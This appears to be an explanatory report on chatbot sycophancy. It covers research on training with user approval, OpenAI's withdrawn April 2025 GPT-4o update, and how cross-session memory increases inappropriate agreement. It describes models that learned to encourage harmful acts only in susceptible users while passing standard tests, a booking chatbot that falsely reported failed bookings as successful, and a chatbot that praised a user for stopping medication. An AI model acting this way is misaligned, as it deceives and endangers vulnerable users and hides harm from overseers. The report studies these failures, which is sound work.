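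The training scored only the last reply in a fixed conversation excerpt. If that reply pleased the user but made the next fifty replies worse, the reward would not have reflected the decline.

### Learning to treat susceptible users differently

Averages over all users can hide a large effect on a few of them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful. Some users, whom the researchers call "gameable", gave a thumbs-up if the chatbot encouraged them, while the rest gave a thumbs-up for sound advice.

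Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could tell the two groups apart because the context included a short description of each user. The descriptions of gameable users hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the result held without such hints. Treating the two groups differently earns more reward because the model can get approval from the 2% without losing any from the other 98%.

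This behavior is hard to detect. If the model encourages every gameable user and nobody else, a test on randomly chosen users will find harmful replies in only 2% of conversations. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity found no difference between this model and the original. Adding safety examples until they made up as much as 75% of the training data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm. When the researchers filtered harmful conversations out of the training data for a ticket-booking chatbot, it stopped lying that failed bookings had succeeded but began talking users out of booking.

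The researchers set up the simulated users to approve of harmful encouragement, so the study shows how training on such feedback affects a model, but not how many real people would give it. The therapy conversations were only one reply long, so the drift was between model versions rather than within a conversation. A deployed chatbot could single out susceptible users in this way only if it could identify them from the conversation or from saved notes about the user.

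### Meta's rubric experiment

Companies increasingly use language models instead of people to score replies during training, so a model might learn to flatter without any user feedback. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, Meta, October 2026) tested this. It also examined human preference data and the effect of user profiles, using the same test messages and grader throughout.

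The test set, SycoDrift, contains 3,298 probes, which are single messages designed to invite inappropriate agreement. Each is written for one of 953 invented users. The probes cover five kinds of content (such as factual claims, moral questions and beliefs about oneself) and seven tactics (such as flattery or emotional pressure). They also vary in how much is at stake and how open the user seems to disagreement. Each claim is labeled in advance as, for example, false, contested or impossible to verify.

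The grader is a language model that sorts each reply into one of seven types, from strong challenge to explicit validation. It combines the reply's type with the label on the claim and flags replies that fail to challenge a claim that warranted it, so agreeing with a true claim doesn't count as sycophancy. The grader matched the majority of three human raters on 92.0% of 299 examples, and the agreed judgment of five experts on 92.9% of another 99. The three raters also wrote the study, so the first check is not fully independent.

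For the training experiment, the researchers started from a list of 3,602 values and selected 20 that seemed likely to make an automated judge favor sycophancy, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They asked Anthropic's Claude Opus to write grading instructions, or rubrics, for each value, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony, for example, rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Each value also had an opposite rubric that suppressed it.

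They then used reinforcement learning to train a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, on each of the 40 rubrics, rewarding replies that a judge scored above the average for the same prompt. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to emphasize a value agreed inappropriately on an average of 39.88% of probes, compared with 36.93% for those trained to suppress it. This average gap had grown steadily, from 0.34 percentage points at step 10 to 2.95. The emphasizing model agreed inappropriately more often for all 20 values, and the gap was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points.

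The effect is consistent but small. A model trained with a neutral judge agreed inappropriately on 37.89% of probes, and emphasizing these values added only about 2 points. The grader's error rate is larger than that difference. Random errors should mostly cancel out because every model answered the same probes, but a tendency by the grader to mistake warmth for agreement would not. The researchers also picked the values most likely to produce an effect. When they tried 20 values chosen at random, some rubrics increased sycophancy and others reduced it. Whether rewarding good qualities makes a model more sycophantic therefore depends on how the rubric defines them.

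This training involved no users or usage data, so a company could make its model more sycophantic just by using an automated judge that rewards supportiveness. Sycophancy in a finished chatbot is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that anyone trained it for engagement.

### Sycophancy from earlier stages of training

Other research supports this. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traced sycophancy through the training stages of fully open models and concluded that it arises mainly in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, while preference training plays a secondary role. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, compared 13 checkpoints from five model families. Models that had only been pretrained rarely abandoned a correct answer because a user objected, but every model with later training did. The two findings are compatible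 if models learn to give in to objections mainly during supervised fine-tuning.

An increase in a behavior during reinforcement learning doesn't prove that the reward favored it. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text that their reward model scored, so emojis could not affect the score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute the rise to the chatbot imitating earlier turns of the conversation.

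All of this counts against engagement rewards being the main origin of sycophancy, but it doesn't rule out that they make it worse. Engagement data can also influence a model before reinforcement learning begins. Nie and colleagues, for example, used predictions of thumbs-ups and continued conversations to help select example replies for supervised fine-tuning. Researchers can check for this in open models, but OpenAI has not published the data needed to check it in ChatGPT.

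### Whether training on approval counts

A defender of OpenAI could say that training on thumbs-ups isn't engagement optimization. A thumbs-up rates a single reply, and a user may give it because the answer was quick and they don't need to come back.

The experiment with hearts supports this objection, because it produced a model that a company trying to maximize time spent would not want. Users often gave hearts as they said goodbye, so the model learned to say goodbye. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the model said it turn after turn. The model also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

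But Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because hearts predicted retention. New users who gave hearts to a 10-percentage-point larger share of replies on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. For thumbs-ups, the figure was 5%. Training on a signal chosen because it predicts return visits is engagement optimization by proxy. The proxy may still fail, because the correlation may not hold once a model is trained on the signal, and Han and colleagues don't report whether their trained models retained more users.

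The objection is right about the signal, because OpenAI's use of thumbs-up data shows that it trained on approval, but this doesn't settle the company's purpose. To show that OpenAI optimized for engagement, critics need evidence of why it chose that signal, or of how much return visits counted when it decided which version to release. The distinction makes little difference to a user whose delusion the chatbot has just endorsed, because training for either approval or engagement can reward the endorsement.

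## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and its withdrawal

Outsiders rarely learn how much weight a company gives to return visits when it chooses which version of a chatbot to release. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is a partial exception. OpenAI published two explanations within a week of withdrawing it, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries later interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for the *New York Times*. The accounts agree on most of the sequence of events but differ on what OpenAI's testers warned about and which user metrics favored the release.

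### Choosing among the candidates

For each update to GPT-4o, OpenAI separately tested many small changes to training, combined the promising ones into a single model and evaluated the result. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers built many versions of the April update with slightly different recipes and kept the few that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety.

Most of these tests were offline evaluations, in which a model answers a fixed set of prompts without real users. The evaluations covered math, coding, chat quality and personality, among other things. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, though OpenAI also checked answers to questions about suicide and health. No launch test tracked sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance and on mirroring (a chatbot's imitation of its user), but their work was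 not yet part of the launch process.

This lack of a sycophancy test is surprising because OpenAI's Model Spec already instructed the model not to be sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic, a competitor, had built such a test in 2022. Tests of ability are no substitute, since a model can solve every equation correctly and still overpraise users' business plans.

OpenAI then ran an A/B test of the remaining candidates, and a version later known inside the company as HH did best. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's replies and were more likely to return to it daily. Only their article mentions the return rate. OpenAI wrote that the users who tried the model seemed to like it and that its A/B tests look at "usage patterns", but didn't say which patterns it considered in this test.

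OpenAI had relied on user preference before. According to its *Model Release Notes*, in August 2024 it released a version of GPT-4o that users tended to prefer in experiments, although it could not say exactly how the replies differed.

### The testers' objection

Before a launch, experienced OpenAI staff also talk to the new model to see whether anything seems wrong, which the company calls a "vibe check". Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, did this for HH. A member of the team told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that HH felt off, was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

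OpenAI gave a milder account. It wrote that some testers found the model slightly off but were more concerned about its tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. This is hard to reconcile with a Slack channel about sycophancy. Both accounts could be literally true if staff discussed sycophancy outside the formal test, and OpenAI said its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while".

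On either account, OpenAI knew that some of its expert testers had doubts. It had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results based only on their impressions. It launched the update because users had responded well, and a week later called the decision "the wrong call". Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought the biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and A/B results over the testers' impressions.

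The A/B test could not settle whether the testers were right to suspect the model of flattering people, because users would be expected to like a model that flattered them. There is still a case for OpenAI's decision, since impressions are hard to verify and a few employees' taste is not obviously a better guide than the preferences of many users.

### Release and withdrawal

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on X that it had improved the model's intelligence and personality. OpenAI told users that GPT-4o was now better at science and at deciding when to save memories, and that it was "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". The quoted phrase may be a favourable description of the eagerness that had bothered the Model Behavior team, though no source makes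 the connection.

The new version was at first available only in ChatGPT, according to Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025). Developers could not use it through the API, the interface that lets other programs send messages to a model, which would have made it hard for outsiders to test systematically.

Complaints started right away. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Willison quotes a reply posted by another user that called an even more absurd product "absolutely brilliant". More seriously, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to make ChatGPT less creepy* (2025) reports that when a user said he was going to stop taking his medication, the chatbot told him it was proud of him. Users picked these examples because they were striking, so the examples don't show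 how common such replies were, but the medication case is the kind of failure that safeguards exist to prevent.

The Decoder reported that Altman soon admitted the model "glazes too much", slang for excessive flattery. OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt late that night.

Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the old and new system prompts, which OpenAI did not publish. The old prompt included an instruction to "match the user's vibe". The new one included instructions to be direct and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". An OpenAI employee at first blamed the original prompt for the behavior. According to Willison, OpenAI later confirmed that the line about the user's vibe was not the cause, and other observers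 said the line was much older than the model update. The prompt change was a stopgap until OpenAI could replace the model.

The replacement began on Monday 28 April and took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new problems. HH had been in general use for about four days.

### OpenAI's explanation of the cause

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its longer account of 2 May explained that the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. The change to user feedback added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable replies. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

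Changes that look harmless separately can cause trouble together, as an invented example shows. Suppose a candid reply outscores a flattering one by 0.08, and each of three changes narrows the gap by 0.03. The candid reply still leads by 0.05 after any one change and by 0.02 after any two. With all three, the flattering reply leads by 0.01, and training starts to favor it. Engineers who tested each change alone would have seen the candid reply score higher in every test.

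The explanation is plausible, but OpenAI presented it as an early assessment. It did not report removing the changes one at a time to see which mattered. It also did not say what the primary signal was, or how fresher data could have weakened it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler account, in which OpenAI's teams analyzed the update and found that training had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. In both accounts, user approval is the main suspected cause.

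It is less clear how new this use of approval was. Willison was surprised that OpenAI had apparently never used thumbs ratings as a reward before, since it had collected them for a couple of years. In its post of 29 April, however, OpenAI describes such ratings as a regular part of how it shapes its models. Perhaps it had used them in some other way before and made them a separate reward signal only with this update.

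OpenAI's plan in that first post to revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" is also somewhat questionable. The change should penalize flattery that people soon tire of, but not flattery they keep enjoying. If OpenAI measured satisfaction by whether people return, it would in effect be training for retention.

### The version that OpenAI restored

OpenAI told users that they were back on an earlier version of GPT-4o with "more balanced" replies. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the only source for the name, identify this version as GG, released in late March. Altman had written, in a post that BGR quotes, that "the last couple of" GPT-4o updates were too sycophantic and annoying. He did not name the versions, but OpenAI's release notes date the two most recent updates to 27 March and 25 April. The company had therefore restored the March update, which its chief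 executive had just criticized.

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost the gains in math, science and coding that GG had brought. OpenAI also adjusted the system prompt of the restored version. In its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report published with the new model that August, OpenAI acknowledged that system prompts affect replies less than further training does.

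The same report suggests how much sycophancy remained after the rollback. On OpenAI's sycophancy test, where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, nearly three times the main GPT-5 model's 0.052. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common with GPT-5 among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The GPT-4o in this comparison was presumably the version restored by the rollback or something close to it. OpenAI gave no score for the withdrawn update, so the figures can't show how much the rollback helped.

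The trouble may have started even before GG. In March, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. GG came out on 27 March, so many of these people may have been talking to an older version. HH probably exaggerated a tendency that GPT-4o already had, which fits the proof by Shapira and colleagues that training on rewards can only amplify what a model already does. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had good reason to ask in May, in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, whether the rollback had solved the problem.

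### Conversation length, user measures and complaints

ChatGPT praised absurd business ideas in short exchanges and became much worse when OpenAI changed the model, so long conversations cannot explain this failure. OpenAI's later statement about long conversations may still be correct for the cases it describes.

This episode is stronger evidence that engagement optimization causes safety drift than most of the evidence so far. User approval was a reward in training and later a reason to release HH despite the testers' doubts. If the four employees are right about the A/B test, OpenAI also chose HH partly because users returned to it more often, which is engagement optimization in the ordinary sense.

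OpenAI may not have wanted a sycophantic model. Staff who believed that people return to a product because it is useful could have read HH's numbers as a sign of quality. Neither account includes evidence that anyone understood what was driving the numbers and welcomed it.

The withdrawal also counts against the crudest accusation, that OpenAI cared only about daily return visits. If that were true, OpenAI would have had a reason to keep HH, but it decided to drop HH two days after the rollout. Still, public ridicule is bad for business, so a company with purely commercial motives might have done the same.

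Users liked HH in testing but hated it after release. The test's averages may have hidden a strongly negative minority. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so even if only 1% disliked the new version, that would have been 5 million people. Repetition may also have mattered, because someone comparing two replies may enjoy a compliment that becomes irritating by the tenth time. OpenAI admitted that it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

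Complaints worked as a safeguard in April because the flattery was blatant and many users found it ridiculous. They protect the people most at risk much less well. Those who wrote to Altman in March were delighted with ChatGPT, and someone whose delusion a chatbot has confirmed has no obvious reason to complain. GG caused no comparable outcry, and GPT-4o remained the default model until August.

### Whether OpenAI adopted the promised tests

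On 2 May OpenAI promised to change how it approves updates. It said it would:

- treat problems of behavior, such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good;
- give more weight to spot checks by its own staff;
- add sycophancy tests to the launch process and improve its other offline evaluations and A/B tests;
- test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec;
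- in some cases, let volunteers try an update before its release;
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI says that by August 2025 it was testing GPT-5 for sycophancy, both offline and in A/B tests. It also went beyond its promise by using a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training. Training against sycophancy addresses the problem more directly than a launch test does, but it makes the test results harder to trust. If the same grader scored replies in training and in testing, GPT-5 may partly have learned to score well with that grader.

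OpenAI apparently ran such tests for small updates as well. *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, quotes an announcement that the company was making GPT-5 warmer and that internal tests showed "no rise in sycophancy", though the announcement gave no figures. The change in personality was subtle, as OpenAI had expected the April update to be.

In October 2025 OpenAI created further test sets, for replies to users with signs of psychosis or mania and for replies that encourage emotional reliance. By November these were part of its standard checks before a launch, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025). The results for GPT-5.1 Instant, a more conversational model, show how OpenAI uses them:

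| Share of acceptable replies | GPT-5 Instant, August | GPT-5 Instant, October | GPT-5.1 Instant, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 25.1% | 94.4% | 88.3% |
| Emotional reliance | 68.8% | 98.6% | 94.5% |

OpenAI called the decline from October to November slight, but the rate of unacceptable replies about doubled on mental health, from 5.6% to 11.7%, and nearly quadrupled on emotional reliance, from 1.4% to 5.5%. The test cases were again deliberately hard, and GPT-5.1 Instant did much better on them than the August version. Early A/B tests suggested a small improvement on mental health and a small decline on emotional reliance, but neither result was statistically conclusive. OpenAI released the model and said it would keep investigating. That may have been reasonable given such mixed results, but evidently a worse score on one of the new tests does not by itself block a launch.

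The tests have improved. For the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), OpenAI used simulated users who react to the model's replies over an extended conversation, and it graded every reply instead of only the last. It found GPT-5.5 Instant largely comparable to the previous version, and saw no increase in undesirable replies when it tried the model on real users.

OpenAI published no separate sycophancy score in the GPT-5.1 report or in the safety section of the GPT-5.5 report, though it may still run the test internally. Outsiders can track how successive models handle mental health, but they can't track sycophancy, the fault that led OpenAI to withdraw the April update.

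OpenAI has also been uneven in how openly it explains changes to its models. In June 2025 it withdrew a version of o4-mini within a week because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content, and it told users why. In February 2026 it explained in some detail that it had, partly by accident, reduced how long one model spends thinking before it answers. But a few weeks earlier, it had made the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational and better at adapting its tone, and its note on that change was two sentences long and listed no known limitations.

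## Memory across conversations

OpenAI gave ChatGPT a much larger memory two weeks before the GPT-4o update that it had to withdraw. Until then, a new chat began with a nearly empty context, so if the chatbot had drifted over hundreds of messages, opening a new chat removed most of the drift. Cross-session memory, which carries information from past conversations into new ones, weakens that reset. It can also preserve a warning that the user is in danger, which a chatbot without memory would miss.

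### How a chatbot remembers

A chatbot remembers past conversations by adding text about them to the context. Usually a language model reads each conversation and writes notes on details that may be useful later, such as "vegetarian" or "lives near San Francisco".

The system then merges new notes with old ones. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) built a simple version of this for an experiment in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. A model read each user's history in blocks of 5,000 tokens. After each block, it rewrote its user profile, a summary of the user's personality, in at most 20 sentences.

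A short profile can go into the context every time, but a large collection of notes needs a search. A common method converts the user's message and each note into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents meaning, and compares them by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a and b are the two embeddings. A value near 1 means the texts are close in meaning, and a value near 0 means they have little in common. The system inserts the notes with the highest values. If it always inserts the top five, it does so even when none of them is relevant to the question.

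The chosen text goes into the context with the user's message, often as part of the system prompt, and can affect any answer. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives the harmless example of someone who once said they like Thai food and later asks what to have for lunch.

### ChatGPT's memory since April 2025

The first version, which OpenAI began testing in February 2024, kept a list of "saved memories". ChatGPT added to the list during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as a request to remember a trip in July. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a post about the feature's history, acknowledges that the entries became outdated and that ChatGPT forgot anything it had not saved.

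On 10 April 2025, ChatGPT also began to draw on users' past chats. A background process, which OpenAI calls dreaming, reads many old conversations and updates the memories without any request from the user. Willison (2025) wrote that the change made "a huge difference", because ChatGPT could now behave as if it recalled earlier conversations. Paying subscribers got the feature first, and free users got a lighter version on 3 June. *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), a post OpenAI kept updating, describes the lighter version as short-term continuity. In the same post, OpenAI told users that ChatGPT becomes more useful the more they use it.

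OpenAI began rolling out a rebuilt memory system for ChatGPT on 4 June 2026, according to the technology site Thurrott. It revises memories as time passes, so that "going to Singapore in July" becomes "went to Singapore in July 2026". OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources. Users can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, though the summary can omit details. A list of sources sometimes appears under a reply, but it may not show everything that shaped the reply.

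Other assistants also use personal data from outside the conversation. Jain and colleagues note that Google's Gemini can use a person's web search history as context, and that the Meta AI app can use Facebook and Instagram data to tailor its replies.

OpenAI judges memory by whether ChatGPT carries useful facts forward, follows the user's preferences and keeps its information current. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* reports that, by the company's own scores, factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026 and adherence to preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%. All three criteria favor using what the system remembers, and none covers cases where a good answer should go against what the user prefers or believes.

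### How a mistaken belief can spread

A chatbot's memory system could record a user's suspicion as fact. In a hypothetical case, Nora sleeps badly during a stressful month at work and begins to suspect that her colleagues are monitoring her. She tells a chatbot about it late one night, and it responds sympathetically for an hour. Afterwards the memory system saves the note "Nora's colleagues are monitoring her," which leaves out that she only suspects this.

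Three weeks later Nora opens a new chat and asks why her work laptop is slow. Because laptops, work and monitoring are close in meaning, the search finds the note and inserts it next to her question. The chatbot gives her the same advice about storage space and open programs that someone with a fresh account would get, but adds that, given the situation with her colleagues, she might want to check for monitoring software.

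In this example of drift across conversations, she may take the remark as independent confirmation because she hadn't mentioned her colleagues in this chat. The remark also becomes part of her chat history, so the next time the system updates its memories, it has two conversations that support the note.

ChatGPT's controls would help Nora only if she already doubted the belief, because she has no reason to delete a note she thinks is true. Some controls also do less than their names suggest. "Don't mention this again" leaves the original source in place, and deleting the old chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it.

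### What a memory profile does to advice

Nobody outside OpenAI can say how often ChatGPT's memory makes errors like this, but several teams have tested whether memory makes models agree more with users. Jain and colleagues recruited 38 American college students who already used chatbots regularly. For two weeks, the students sent their ordinary questions to a study chatbot, which ran on GPT-4.1 Mini and kept everything in one continuous conversation. On average, each student sent 90 queries, and the conversation reached 34,416 tokens.

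The researchers then gave five models ten requests for personal advice, adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In all ten cases, the forum had decided that the poster had behaved badly. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the user had done something wrong. GPT-4o judged the replies and agreed with the majority of three human raters 81.5% of the time.

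Each model answered under four conditions: with no context, with a student's real conversation, with a memory profile made from that conversation, and with unrelated synthetic chats of the same length. The table gives the share of sycophantic replies without context and the change in percentage points under each of the other conditions. Changes in parentheses are not statistically significant.

| Model | No context | Unrelated chats | Student's conversation | Memory profile |
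|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9.2 | +11.7 | +45.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | (−0.6) | (+2.1) | +32.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +5.3 | +4.5 | +16.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | −8.8 | (+4.9) | (+2.8) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15.2 | +24.7 | (−6.3) |

The "+45%" that Jain and colleagues report for Gemini is an increase of 45 percentage points in the probability of a sycophantic reply, not a relative change. They scored each reply as 0 or 1 and fitted a linear regression, which gave a coefficient of 0.450. Gemini's rate therefore rose from 30% to roughly 75%, a relative increase of about 150%. Strictly, the coefficient describes students who were neither men nor liberals, but gender and politics made no significant difference.

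For the first three models in the table, a profile of at most 20 sentences had a much larger effect than the whole conversation it came from. This may be because the prompt containing the profile also included instructions to pick out the user's personality traits and use them in the reply. Jain and colleagues suspect that such instructions matter more than the information itself. They could have tested this by giving the same instructions with an empty profile, but didn't.

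The two exceptions are also less clear than they look. When the researchers analyzed all kinds of context together, the profile raised GPT-5.1's rate by a significant 5.8 points, so it may have a small effect. Llama 4 Scout produced gibberish with many of the long contexts, and the researchers had to exclude those cases.

The scenarios were also very mild. In one, someone wants to leave a Super Bowl party with less than two minutes left in a game that is already decided, which many sensible people would find acceptable. The rewriting may also have removed details that led the forum to its verdict. The comparison between conditions still holds, because every model got the same ten requests in each condition. It shows that a profile can make a model much less critical of the user, but it doesn't show that a profile weakens a safeguard.

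In a separate test, the students rated how closely a model's explanations of American policy matched their own politics. Including a student's conversation in the context made no significant difference on average. But when the conversation let the model infer the student's views very accurately, its explanations moved towards those views by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

### Matching and mismatched profiles

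Because Jain and colleagues gave each model only genuine profiles, they couldn't tell whether a stranger's profile would have had the same effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this at Meta with the same probes and grader as in their training experiment. They ran 14 models under 13 conditions, varying the profile and the conversation before the probe.

Placing a one-paragraph profile of the right invented user directly before the probe raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points, while a profile of a different user changed it little. When the researchers put 32,000 tokens of math, science and coding questions before the probe, inappropriate agreement fell by 1.45 points. Neither the length of the context nor the presence of a profile can explain the increase, so the profile's content must matter.

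Adding a profile increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately on 34.2% of probes in which the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% of those in which the user seemed open to it. The overall average without a profile was about 22%, so the average increase of seven points is a relative increase of about a third. On average, the models were no more resistant to the profile on high-stakes probes, where the increase was 6.99 points, than on medium-stakes ones, where it was 6.94.

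The profile had less effect when it was further from the probe. With 32,000 tokens of technical text between them, the profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by only 3.87 points compared with technical text alone. With conversation from the same invented user in between, it added 1.82 points, perhaps because that conversation already revealed much of what the profile contained. A personal conversation without a profile also raised inappropriate agreement, by 1.70 to 2.55 points, even when it came from a different user.

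If ChatGPT's memory behaves similarly, it will have the most influence at the start of a new chat, when little else is in the context. Without memory, a user whose last conversation had gone wrong would get a fresh start at that point.

The increase that Jain and colleagues measured for Gemini is more than twice the largest one in Meta's experiment. Differences in method probably explain much of this gap, because Jain and colleagues told the models in the prompt to use the profile and asked only for verdicts on the user's own conduct. Meta's figure is also biased, because the researchers wrote each probe to elicit agreement with one particular invented user, while most questions real people ask have little to do with their profiles. Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the experiment a stress test and give no estimate of how often deployed chatbots agree inappropriately because of memory.

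### Memory where it doesn't belong

Even an accurate note can do harm if the system uses it for the wrong question. For *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,700 test questions for 20 users, based on a public collection of long conversations. They gave the questions to six models, each without memory and with four memory systems. Some questions had nothing to do with the user's stored details, others tested whether the model kept repeating the same details, and 400 invited sycophancy.

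Memory lowered overall scores by a relative 26.2% to 61.1%. Part of this decline is automatic, because a chatbot that doesn't know about a user's hobbies can't bring them up in an unrelated answer. Questions on repetition also make up just over half of the test. The questions on sycophancy are more informative. On a scale where 100 means complete resistance to false factual claims, GPT-4o Mini scored 81.0 without memory and between 37.8 and 44.4 with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 88.6 to between 55.8 and 62.0.

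Half of the sycophancy questions referred to things the user had never told the chatbot. Giving GPT-4o Mini real memories made it much more likely to confirm these invented ones, and its score for rejecting them fell from 68.5 to between 22.2 and 26.8. If Nora mistakenly wrote that the chatbot had already agreed her phone was bugged, a system like this might well go along with her.

Hu and colleagues found two likely reasons. The memory systems retrieved notes even for unrelated questions, and the models gave each token of memory more than twice as much attention as each token of the question. Filtering or compressing the notes helped a little but often made useful personalization worse.

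Better recall didn't bring better restraint either. With GPT-4o Mini, an elaborate system called MEMOS scored 77.9 on a separate recall test, compared with 48.7 for a simple search. On OP-Bench, the simple search scored 56.0 and MEMOS scored 41.9. A third system did poorly on both tests, so the trade-off isn't universal. Still, OpenAI's rising recall scores don't show whether ChatGPT has got any better at ignoring what it remembers.

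None of the three teams tested memory as ChatGPT's users experience it. Developers cannot access the feature through the API, so researchers have to build substitutes. The teams also scored single replies, so they couldn't tell whether small increases in agreement add up over months of use.

### Crises that began with the upgrade

Some people who went through a crisis while using ChatGPT, or watched a relative go through one, believe that the April 2025 upgrade contributed. Futurism, a technology news site, spoke to a man whose wife came to believe that she had found spiritual entities inside ChatGPT. He compared dates with another husband in the same position, and found that both marriages had started to deteriorate soon after the upgrade. Chad Nicholls, an entrepreneur and machine learning researcher, had told ChatGPT about growing up in an abusive religious community. He said that during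 an obsession that lasted about six months, the chatbot took on a religious tone and kept returning to painful moments from his youth. He had no logical explanation for this "other than the long-term memory".

Several lawsuits make similar claims. The family of Austin Gordon, a Colorado man who died by suicide at 40, alleges that GPT-4o's memory stored what he told the chatbot and reused it to create deeper intimacy.

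The testimony is worth taking seriously as a description of what ChatGPT did. A user can tell when a chatbot in a new chat brings up a childhood he described weeks earlier, which it couldn't do without memory. The testimony is much weaker evidence of what caused the crises. Reporters looked for people who had been through a crisis, and hundreds of millions of others used ChatGPT without one. People who look back for the moment when things went wrong are also likely to settle on a date they have since read about.

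The bigger problem is that the model changed in the same weeks. The memory upgrade fell between GG and HH, the two sycophantic versions of GPT-4o released on 27 March and 25 April. A subscriber whose crisis began that spring would have had both the new memory and a sycophantic model. Their effects are hard to separate even in principle, because HH itself changed how the model used memory. At least some of the trouble also started before the upgrade, since Altman was already getting emails from enthralled users in March.

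OpenAI's statement on 2 May that it had no evidence that memory broadly increased sycophancy offers little reassurance. The memory upgrade was only three weeks old, and the company's launch process didn't include a sycophancy test, so it may not have had a good way to detect an increase. In the later experiments, sycophancy did increase in most of the models tested, although those experiments used other memory systems.

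OpenAI could probably settle much of this from its own records, because users didn't all get the upgrade at once. Neowin's *ChatGPT gets big memory upgrade* reports that subscribers in the United Kingdom and the European Economic Area were among those who had to wait. In an invented example, signs of delusion rise from 7 to 12 per 10,000 among American subscribers that spring, and from 7 to 10 among British ones. If both groups used the same models, the models and everything else they shared would account for about 3 of the American increase of 5, and memory for the other 2. This method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. Detecting such a small difference would also take a very large number of users, which OpenAI has.

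### Memory as a safeguard

Ordinary chatbot memory is badly suited to carrying warning signs from one chat to the next. In 2024 OpenAI said it was steering ChatGPT away from remembering sensitive information, such as health details, unless users asked it to. This protects privacy, but a chatbot that followed the policy strictly would forget that a user had been suicidal the week before, even if it remembered her favorite band.

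In May 2026 OpenAI announced "safety summaries", a separate kind of memory made up of short factual notes about earlier signs that a user may harm themselves or someone else. A model trained specifically in safety reasoning writes the notes, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time that it doesn't specify.

OpenAI tested the change on simulated high-risk cases that ran across several conversations. With GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. As with its figures for single conversations, OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates or say whether the improvements are relative.

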